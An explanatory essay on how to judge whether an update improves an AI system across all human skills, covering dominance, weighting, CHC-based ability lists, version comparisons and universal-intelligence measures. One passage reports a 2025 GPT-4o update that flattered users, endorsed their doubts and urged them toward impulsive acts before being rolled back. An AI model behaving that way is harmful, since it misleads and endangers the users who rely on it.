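# Measuring whether a change improves an AI system across all human skills

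## What it means for a change to make an AI system better at everything

Developers constantly change AI systems by training a model further, replacing part of its training data, rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to new tools. Each time, somebody has to decide whether to keep the result. The decision is fairly easy for a system with one job. For example, a chess program that wins 600 of 1,000 games against its predecessor is the better chess program. But people use a system like ChatGPT to write software, check a proof, draft a letter of condolence or talk through a divorce, and a change that helps with the software can make the letter worse. Researchers in AI evaluation, the part of the field that builds and criticises tests, have not yet solved the problem of how to tell whether such a change is an improvement across everything people can do.

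A *version* is an AI system before or after a given change. A *skill* is something people can do well or badly, such as proving theorems or calming angry customers. A *task* is one piece of work that a tester gives the system as evidence about a skill, such as proving a particular theorem. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. A *capability profile* lists a system's scores for each skill without combining them. A *general criterion* is a rule for deciding which of two versions is better across all human skills.

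### Two versions and four skills

Suppose a developer turns version A into version B and tests both on four skills, scoring each from 0 to 100. "Reading a conversation" here means understanding what the speakers want and how they feel.

| Skill | Version A | Version B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs | 50 | 90 | +40 |
| Programming | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| Reading a conversation | 50 | 40 | −10 |
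| Remembering last week's instructions | 50 | 10 | −40 |

Whether B is an improvement depends on what "better" means, and the word has at least three natural readings.

The strictest standard is dominance. B dominates A if it scores at least as well on every skill and better on at least one. B does not dominate A, because it got worse at conversation and memory. A does not dominate B either, because B is far better at proofs and programs. Dominance therefore leaves the two unranked, which is different from ranking them equal. Dominance requires no view about which skills matter more, since anyone who gives every skill some positive weight must prefer the dominant version. But it often gives no ranking, especially when the list of skills is long. If a change were equally likely to improve or worsen each skill, independently of the others, B would dominate A one time in 16 with four skills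 and about one time in a million with twenty. Real skills do not change independently, so the true odds are probably better. Still, a list of everything people can do has many more than twenty entries, and B cannot dominate A if it is worse at any of them.

One can instead add up the scores. B then has 220 points and A has 200, so B wins. This looks like a rule free of opinions, but adding the scores treats a point of proof-writing as worth exactly a point of memory. Let w₁ to w₄ be the weights of the four skills, in the order of the table, with a sum of 1. B's lead over A is then

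40w₁ + 30w₂ − 10w₃ − 40w₄.

B leads by 5 points when each skill has a quarter of the weight. If memory has weight w and the other three skills share the rest equally, the lead is 20 − 60w, so B falls behind when memory counts for more than a third. We can't determine from the scores whether memory should get a quarter of the weight or 40%. The units cause the same problem. On a harder memory test, A might have scored 20 and B 4, which would have shrunk the loss from 40 points to 16 even though both systems were the same.

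The remaining interpretation is "better for a stated purpose". A mathematician who starts a fresh session for every problem should take B, while an office that relies on standing instructions should keep A and might reasonably refuse any system that scores under 30 on memory, however good its proofs. A stated purpose makes the comparison manageable because it determines how to weight the skills or what minimum score to require. Most buyers should probably choose this way, but this answers a narrower question than whether a system is better at everything people can do. That question involves no particular purpose, and a developer who tried to average over all purposes would need a weight for each one, which is the same problem the total score has.

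### How often real updates are mixed

This matters more because profiles like B's seem to be common, even when the skills measured are all technical and closely related. *AutoLab* (2026), a set of 36 long research and engineering tasks, compares four older models with their successors from the same companies. Three of the successors did modestly better overall. The fourth, Qwen 3.6 Plus, did worse than Qwen 3.5 Plus. It kept a strong score on developing models, but its scores on puzzles, system optimisation and programming graphics chips fell to zero or close to it. MiMo v2.5 Pro, one of the three that improved, got better at developing models but worse at programming graphics chips.

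An average can hide most of a large loss. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had AI models score emotional-support conversations on nine qualities, each from 1 to 10. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points. The combined score for all nine qualities fell by only 0.32, so a developer who looked at it alone would have seen a slight dip. If the combined score is a plain mean, the other eight qualities fell by an average of only about 0.05 points. These figures call for some caution, because on a separate set of conversations between people, the AI judges agreed only weakly with the participants' own ratings. The loss also depended on how GPT-5 was instructed. Adding one sentence telling it to listen and not to solve raised its score for restraint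 by 3.46 points, above the level GPT-4.1 reached without such an instruction. A comparison of versions therefore has to specify whether it is testing a model's default behaviour or its behaviour with added instructions.

An update can also improve a single skill overall while making some cases worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied how well models judge whether a document answers a search query. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did this better overall than the 3.1 model, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older model had got right. Some of these reversals may be chance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covered five updates within model families and six benchmarks, and found no single signal, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, that predicts which correct answers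 an update will turn wrong. If we divide skills finely enough, then, one real version will hardly ever dominate another.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI systems as improving rapidly but remaining "jagged", because the leading ones answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still have trouble counting the objects in a picture. A jagged system can improve for years without any single update making it better at every skill.

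### Yampolskiy's statement of the problem

The difficulty is older than these systems. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a 2015 survey of programs that rewrite their own code, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had to begin with what counts as an improvement. He explains that a program with one task improves when it solves the same problems faster, with less memory, or with fewer errors. This test fails for general-purpose software because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to claim that the updated version is an improvement at all. He asks how one would compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker.

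He goes further at one point and writes that "No change is strictly an improvement", meaning that every change involves a trade-off. This is too strong, since he himself notes that almost any system does better with more memory or a faster processor. Repairing an obvious fault can also help everywhere. The weaker claim that a gain *may* come with a loss is enough to cause problems for a general criterion, and recent comparisons of model versions support it.

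Yampolskiy proposed measuring general intelligence instead of comparing systems skill by skill. He argued that people chiefly want self-improving software to become more intelligent, and that one can approximate intelligence with IQ tests adapted to machines, provided that the results correlate well with the general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. If skills rise and fall together, such a test could replace the separate skill scores, and nobody would need to set weights by hand. The proposal depends on that condition, which the four-skill example does not meet. Two scores went up and two went down, and a test built mostly from proofs and programs would have rated B far above A. Yampolskiy also acknowledged that the testing of intelligence beyond the human range was in its infancy.

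### Is "intelligence" just another word for "better"?

The economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea of a single quantity of betterness in *The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He imagines someone who discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, then uses those advantages to refine the theory, and after a few rounds can conquer the world. He says the story sounds silly because "betterness" is mostly a concept about people and what they want, and there is little reason to expect one discoverable thing behind it.

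Hanson then discusses the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves its own intelligence faster and faster. He thinks the people who fear it use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. When we call a person or a company intelligent, we mean that they have many useful capabilities. Making them broadly smarter requires improving a wide range of those capabilities, and there is generally no quick way to do that. He allows an exception when something has been holding many abilities down at once, as a drug can, because removing it improves them all together.

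One commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that the comparison was unfair. The commenter argued that a theory of betterness is an empty idea because no one could find a mechanism shared by a better cup of tea and a better car. Intelligence is narrower, and there may well be mechanisms that support all kinds of intelligent behaviour, so improving those would raise performance generally. Hanson's answer, as the commenter quotes it, is that theories of betterness can exist but are unlikely to add great power. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) gives a later defence that assumes even less. It argues that an intelligence explosion only requires intelligence to exist in the fuzzy way that all concepts do.

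The commenter is right that intelligence is a narrower notion than betterness, and nothing Hanson says rules out a common mechanism. Such a mechanism would explain why many skills improved, but a developer comparing two versions would still need tests to find out whether they had. Another commenter suggests that, even without a theory of intelligence, one could add a batch of neurons to a simulated brain and see whether it runs mazes better. That test would only show whether the brain had improved at mazes. A criterion for *all* human skills has to cover comforting the bereaved and telling a joke as well as solving puzzles, which brings it closer to Hanson's betterness than to anything an IQ test measures.

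If a shared mechanism accounts for most of a system's ability, a change that strengthens it should raise nearly the whole profile, and dominance, or something close to it, should be common. The mixed updates described above fit Hanson's view better, but they are weak evidence. Each pair of versions is close together in time, and the small gains and losses of one update could easily hide a mechanism that raises most skills over several years.

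### Who has to decide

Developers who choose between candidate models face the question most often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such choice. The company tests each candidate on benchmarks for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treats the results as a proxy for usefulness. Its experts talk to the model, safety testers check it, and a small number of users try it in a live comparison with the current version. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, put the total at hundreds of separate signals for one release.

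In April 2025 these signals conflicted over an update to the model GPT-4o. The benchmarks looked good and the trial users seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no rule for weighing a tester's unease against a good benchmark score, and it released the update because of the users' response. Within days it was clear that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them into impulsive acts, and the company restored the earlier version. Each change in the update had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, so a general criterion needs to compare whole versions rather than separate changes. OpenAI also promised afterwards to block a release over faults such as deception or unreliability even when other measures look good, which means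 that a model can no longer make up for such a fault by doing well elsewhere.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced the three-week-old version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free ChatGPT, with one meant to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), answers in OpenAI's health test, HealthBench, became about 12% shorter, but the score on that test fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and the new version made more factual errors on all six of the company's measures. It still made fewer factual errors than the August model, so whether accuracy improved depends on which earlier version it is compared with. The announcement gave no comparative figures for flattery, which the change was also meant to reduce.

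Developers sometimes knowingly give some skills more weight than others. Users complained that GPT-5.2 wrote badly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found that it could solve extremely hard problems but was poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one critic's impression, but it is close to the profile of version B.

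Programs that edit themselves need a criterion even more than developers do, because no one is there to overrule a bad score. One of Hanson's commenters thought the task hopeless, arguing that a system can evaluate only an intelligence equal to its own and cannot tell whether a smarter successor is sane. That overstates the case, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding it. The objection is harder to dismiss for skills that have no such check, such as reading a conversation.

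### The parts of a criterion

Applying a general criterion involves a series of choices, and the table of four skills shows almost none of them. Somebody had to decide which skills to list, and why to include conversation but not cooking. They also had to choose the tasks that stand for each skill, perhaps 200 transcripts for reading a conversation, and the scoring method that gave B a 40. The four scores then need a combining rule, such as a formula or a vote, to turn them into one ranking. Finally, somebody has to decide whether 220 against 200 is more than luck, and whether it justifies replacing A when memory has dropped to 10. If developers or a program keep selecting changes by the same verdict, they are optimising for it, and a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it is optimised for (Goodhart's law).

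## Listing the human abilities to be measured

A developer who wants to test every human skill needs a list of them, and two prominent proposals base their lists on psychology. Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century and have used the results to sort those abilities into a few groups. If the groups cover most of what a mind can do, a developer could test each group instead of attempting the impossible task of testing every skill separately.

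### How psychologists arrive at a list

The best-known list of this kind is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. Researchers give many people many short tests and calculate the correlation between scores on each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together in a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

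Suppose 1,000 people take two word tests and two tests of picturing shapes. The word tests correlate with each other at 0.64, and so do the shape tests, but each word test correlates with each shape test at only 0.32. One verbal ability and one spatial ability can explain this pattern. If each test correlates at 0.8 with the ability behind it, two tests of the same ability should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A word test and a shape test should correlate at 0.64 × r, where r is the correlation between the two abilities. Since they correlate at 0.32, r must be 0.5. People with strong verbal ability tend to have strong spatial ability too, and a general ability above both could account for that.

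CHC has three levels like these. Narrow abilities, such as remembering which unrelated things were paired, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as short-term memory or reasoning about new problems, are in the middle, and general ability is at the top. Carroll published his version in 1993 after analysing more than 460 datasets. According to *Giftedness*, a review of theories of intelligence, Horn and Cattell rejected the single general ability that Carroll accepted, and the psychologist Kevin McGrew combined the two schemes in 1997.

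The number of broad abilities listed has changed over time. Carroll listed eight. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* describes a version with nine and treats the model as open to additions. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a later list by McGrew with 16, including smell, touch and physical coordination.

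Factor analysis can find an ability only if somebody has written tests for it. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, a review written from an African perspective, lists 19 countries as the sources of Carroll's data, of which only South Africa is in Africa. The method also depends on differences between people. If everyone in a sample could remember yesterday's conversation equally well, everyone would get the same score on a test of that ability and no factor would appear, even though a machine might lack the ability completely.

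### Ten domains for a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC into a test for AI systems. McGrew is one of its 33 authors. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten domains, each worth 10 of the 100 points, and the paper reports scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

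| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging information | 2 | 4 |
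| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information across sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The tests of memory storage include summarising the ending of a draft novel the user shared the day before and repeating a shopping list from an earlier session. Both models scored zero on every part of this domain. Hendrycks and colleagues think the inability to store memories may be the most important obstacle to AGI, because a system that cannot keep what it learns must relearn the context each time.

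GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain and better in seven, so it dominates GPT-4 on this list. But the list omits knowing when not to give advice, where GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 in the emotional-support study. Adding one ability to the list can be enough to stop one model from dominating another.

The scores are also rough. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks for people to grade by hand and accept that graders could reach different totals. They award marks in whole points, so a small gain or loss may not show up. Both models got 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts, so we can't tell from the scores whether GPT-5 invents fewer. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that could prove important new theorems would get the same 10 points.

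Researchers were still using these figures in 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, groups the ten domains into two dimensions and takes its scores from the original table, although GPT-5 was more than a year old by then. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, and checked it against several definitions of AGI. A definition based on task performance supported the claim, but the ten domains did not. He did all the scoring himself and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so his result is better evidence of how much the choice of definition matters than of what the latest systems can do.

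### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed a different list at Google DeepMind. They drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind. Their list has eight basic faculties:

- perception, or taking in information from the senses
- generation, or producing text, speech and actions
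- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits

They added two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, because both combine several of the basic ones.

Testers would first give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should preferably be *held-out*, meaning that developers have not seen them and models have not trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent the population in age, sex and similar characteristics. Finally, the testers would calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.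 If it beats 300 of 400 adults on memory, it is at the 75th percentile.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues think a system below the human median on even one faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They illustrate this with three imaginary systems and report no scores for real ones. They say good tests are still lacking for much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so a developer could not yet use the full procedure to choose between two versions of a system.

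*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that "human-level" could refer to the best person at a task, a random person or an average of everyone. Percentiles from a human sample remove this ambiguity, because a developer can say exactly which standard a system has met. But percentiles can hide progress. Suppose everyone in the sample remembers between 5 and 20 words from a list. A system that improves from zero words to four still ranks below everyone, and one that improves from 25 to 200 still ranks above everyone. Percentiles could miss many changes this way, because an AI system's abilities are often far outside the human range.

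### Where the lists disagree

Both proposals have ten entries, but the entries divide up the mind differently.

| Ability | Ten domains | Ten faculties |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A domain | Outside the faculties, but measured as well |
| Metacognition | No domain of its own | A faculty |
| Social cognition | Spread over several domains | A composite faculty |
| Attention | No domain of its own | A faculty |
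| Memory | Three domains | Two faculties, learning and memory, and part of executive functions |
| General knowledge | A domain | Part of memory |
| Mathematics | A domain | Part of reasoning and problem solving |
| Seeing and hearing | Two domains | Part of perception |
| Making images | Up to 3 points | No entry |
| Controlling a body | Left out | Part of generation |
| Touch | Left out | Mentioned but not developed |

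Burnell and colleagues keep speed separate because it depends partly on hardware and the network. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of a machine's sensors and motors. They test some social abilities, such as recognising emotions in faces, but reasoning about what other people believe counts for only 2 points out of 100. They don't list negotiation or persuasion, which DeepMind's list includes under social cognition.

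These differences can reverse a verdict. Suppose version B answers twice as fast as version A and just as accurately, but is worse at negotiating and at judging how likely its own answers are to be right. On the list of ten domains, B gains in speed and loses nothing, so B dominates A. On the list of ten faculties, B loses in social cognition and metacognition and gains nothing, so A dominates B. Even the dominance standard therefore requires an opinion about which skills matter, because someone has to choose which skills to list.

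The two groups could also disagree about what counts as having an ability. Suppose a developer adds a file where the system keeps notes between sessions. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system can do regardless of how it does it, and they test it together with its built-in tools, so the file could raise its memory score. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids. They call very long prompts and external search "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. A strict grader applying their criteria might still give the system zero for storage.

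### Are equal weights fair?

Hendrycks and colleagues gave all ten domains the same weight to encourage breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. But even with equal weights, the total score depends on how one divides the list. CHC has a single broad ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues split into two domains. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally raises GPT-5's total from 57 to 61 and GPT-4's from 27 to 28.

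Other researchers have used the same theory with very different weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) rates how general an AI system is using a shorter list based on CHC, and gives half the total weight to sensory and motor skills. A system with none of these skills could score at most 0.5 out of 1. Teaching it to control a robot arm could raise this score a lot without changing its score on the ten domains.

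Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that equal weights are themselves a strong claim. A slow system can still learn and reason, he says, while one that cannot retain anything lacks something essential to intelligence. He would calculate the weight of each domain as

w = λg + (1 − λ)s,

where g reflects how closely the ability goes with general ability in people, and s reflects how much other abilities depend on it. Both sets of values add up to 1 across the ten domains. He suggests trying values of λ between 0.6 and 0.9 and reporting the range of totals next to the equal-weight score.

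Reynolds also gives an example set of weights, from 6% for speed to 14% for reasoning. With these, GPT-5 would score about 64 and GPT-4 about 30. GPT-5 still scores higher because it does at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, but the improvement grows from 30 points to 34.

Reynolds's example weights fit his argument badly, though. Memory storage gets 7%, down from 10%, so GPT-5 loses fewer points for the fault he considers so serious. This is probably because he relies on human data. Almost everyone whom psychologists test can form new memories, so the results can't show how much a mind would lose if it could form none.

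Reynolds also objects that a single round of testing cannot show whether an ability lasts. He proposes teaching a system new facts and testing it again after 24 hours, 72 hours and a week, each time in a fresh session without notes. If it learned 20 facts and later remembered 14, 10 and 6 of them, its score for lasting learning would be (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5. These repeated tests would be a useful addition for memory but seem less necessary for reasoning. He imagines a model's reasoning score falling from 70% to 30% overnight. Since an unchanged model doesn't forget how to reason overnight, such a fall would mean, as he suggests himself, that the first score depended on something in the earlier session.

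### Do human abilities describe machines?

A deeper objection is that CHC describes how people differ from one another, and AI systems may not differ in the same ways. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. Six older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took adapted parts of a standard adult IQ test, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. All six were at or above the 99.5th percentile of people in working memory. Five were at or above the 99th in verbal comprehension, but five of the six were below the 1st in perceptual reasoning, which involves puzzles with shapes and pictures.

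The scores varied widely even within verbal comprehension. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was above the 99.9th percentile on general information and at the 9th on vocabulary. The IQ test groups these two abilities because people who do well on one usually do well on the other. The model's combined result, the 82nd percentile, describes neither score well.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote nine harder tests with a total of 428 questions. For example, the longest strings to remember had 1,600 items, compared with at most nine in the human version. They gave these tests to six Gemini versions, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of the nine tests for the first, fourth and last versions.

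| Test | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| The same kind of puzzle in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Reversing a string of numbers | 38.9 | 88.9 | 100.0 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

The estimated odds of a correct answer, adjusted for the difficulty of the tests and questions, were about 52 times as high for 3.1 Pro as for 1.5 Flash. A developer who saw only that figure would not know that progress on the last test had been slow. Progress in visual reasoning was similarly uneven across four OpenAI models that could process images, ending with GPT-5.4.

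Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that the design of these models favours language and that more data and computing power may not correct this. But in their own figures for the algebra puzzles, the gap between words and pictures fell from 20 points for 2.5 Pro to zero for 3.1 Pro, which weakens that explanation for those puzzles. They also call visual-perceptual organisation largely stagnant, which fits the early results on the test of missing parts of pictures better than the later ones. That test has only 49 questions, so it's hard to be confident about the exact rate of progress.

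3.1 Pro beat 1.5 Flash on all nine tests, so it dominates 1.5 Flash. Only one of the five steps from one version to the next is a case of dominance. Each of the others fails because the newer version got one or two fewer questions right on a single test. This supports the possibility, raised earlier, that small losses in single updates can hide a broad improvement over several years. Whether that improvement comes from a general factor in machines is a separate question. The tests also cannot measure much further improvement, because the last two versions got every question right on all four tests of working memory.

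Galatzer-Levy and colleagues warn against assuming that abilities relate to each other in AI models as they do in the human brain. But a list of abilities arguably does not have to describe how a machine works. Burnell and colleagues call theirs a practical framework and a starting point, and say they did not aim for the definitive account of cognition. Psychologists can use CHC in a similar way. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* considers it a good example of its type partly because it is compatible with several theories of how the mind works.

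I'd expect nothing less than that reply to be enough for finding weaknesses.

A zero for memory storage is worth knowing about whatever theory lies behind the list. But if the list is only a convenience when we apply it to machines, we lose a shortcut that works for people. A short vocabulary test can stand in for much of a person's verbal comprehension because the two are correlated. Without that shortcut, testers have to check many more of the narrow abilities directly.

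### Crafts, professions and skills of the future

Neither list has an entry for plumbing, nursing or cooking. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude specialised know-how because they want to measure what well-educated people can commonly do. Burnell and colleagues include legal, medical and financial knowledge under memory, but a system can know a lot of medicine and still be bad at calming a frightened patient. They note that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could help with cooking or manufacturing, but leave the details for later. Fletcher and Khan prefer to define AGI using a rival list by the psychologist Howard Gardner, which has separate entries for music, bodily movement and understanding nature but doesn't cover professions either.

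Jobs are plausibly combinations of the listed abilities. A nurse, for example, needs memory, perception and social cognition, so a system that improves at all three should become more useful to nurses. But Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to demonstrate how the faculties relate to performance in real work. They recommend testing a system on the actual job before deploying it, so a developer cannot rely on the list alone.

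Skills that don't exist yet are even harder to list. Carroll's newest data came from 1987, before anyone had built a website. People who later learned to build websites used reasoning, reading and memory, which were already on the list, but they also had to learn something new. Hendrycks and colleagues give just 1 point out of 100 to adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, and GPT-5 did not get that point. DeepMind's list treats learning as a whole faculty, but it is one of the faculties that still lack good tests.

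## Defining general ability without a list of skills

Because any list of human abilities leaves something out, some researchers have tried to define general ability without one. One proposal counts a system's performance in every environment a computer could simulate. Another measures how efficiently the system learns tasks that are new to it. Both still require a choice of weights, as a list does.

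### Scoring a system on every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this definition into a formula. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that responds to those actions with observations and a numerical reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

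The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- μ is one environment, and Σ means adding up the results for all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
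- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favoured simple ones to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also reward this preference. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

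This measure ranks broad systems above narrow ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess has little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that records which actions led to rewards, and mostly repeats the best ones, scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

But the same weights make the formula a poor guide to human skills. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits. Its weight would be a decimal with about 300 zeros after the point. A program that simulated an angry customer would be far longer, so its weight would be even smaller. A version that became much better at calming customers, and at nothing else, would score almost exactly the same as before. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for defining intelligence this way.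 That seems right, at least for comparing versions, because a situation isn't more important to people just because it is simple, even if simple explanations are more likely to be true.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Finding K for an environment requires showing that no shorter program describes it. Running all the shorter programs wouldn't settle this, because some would run forever and there is no general way to tell which ones will stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition, not a practical test. For testing, they suggest using a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time.

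José Hernández-Orallo's older C-Test used such a measure to grade letter puzzles. Continuing "a, d, g, j" with "m" has a complexity of 9, and continuing "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" with "g" has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter say that people who took the C-Test got plausible results. Their main criticism is that the test-taker only answers questions and never has to act in an environment that responds.

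### How the choice of machine can reverse a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But each extra bit in K halves an environment's weight, so if the simulating program is 20 bits long, the weight can change by a factor of about a million.

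Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Version A has an expected reward of 0.8 in the maze and 0.4 in the card game, and version B has the reverse. On one machine, the shortest program for the maze is two bits long and the one for the card game is four. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | Score of A | Score of B |
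|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.225 | 0.150 |
| Second | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.150 | 0.225 |

A is better on the first machine and B on the second, although neither version has changed.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that such reversals can happen even when the sum includes every environment. It describes an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or no reward forever. The weights are chosen so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the total. Every agent that starts with the good action then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the bad one scores below 0.001. Swapping the two outcomes swaps the scores. So if versions A and B start with different actions, one choice of machine gives A a nearly perfect score and B a score near zero, and another choice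 does the opposite. With a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. In 2007 Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change the ranking of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. It is hard to say which machines count as simple or natural. One could require that a short program can translate between a candidate machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter describe one serious attempt to find a natural machine by mathematics alone, which failed.

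Dominance requires no weights, but Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For any agent, one can construct an environment that gives full reward for behaving exactly like that agent and none for behaving differently. A rival that is better almost everywhere else will still do worse there. If the list of skills includes everything computable, dominance can never show that a change was an improvement.

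### Is improvement at everything possible?

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorems are the basis of a well-known argument that no system can be better in general. The theorems show that any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem has the same weight. Some critics of Legg and Hutter concluded from this that universal intelligence was impossible.

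A search through three boxes shows how the theorems work. Each box is either empty or contains a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. One method opens the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3 and the other in the order 3, 2, 1. Both find their first prize on the first try in four arrangements, the second try in two and the third try in one. The remaining arrangement has no prizes. A cleverer way of choosing the next box wouldn't help, because knowing what is in one box doesn't help predict what is in the others.

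Now suppose that in the real world box 1 always contains a prize. The first method always succeeds immediately, while the second does so in only two of the four arrangements that can occur. The first method is slower only in arrangements that never occur, so it dominates the second.

The real world has many regularities of this kind. For example, objects don't usually vanish, and a road that was there yesterday is probably there today. A change that helps a system use such regularities could improve it at every human skill without contradicting the theorems. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it gives some environments more weight than others. But the theorems do imply that a useful measure of general ability must weight problems unequally, because otherwise every search method would get the same score.

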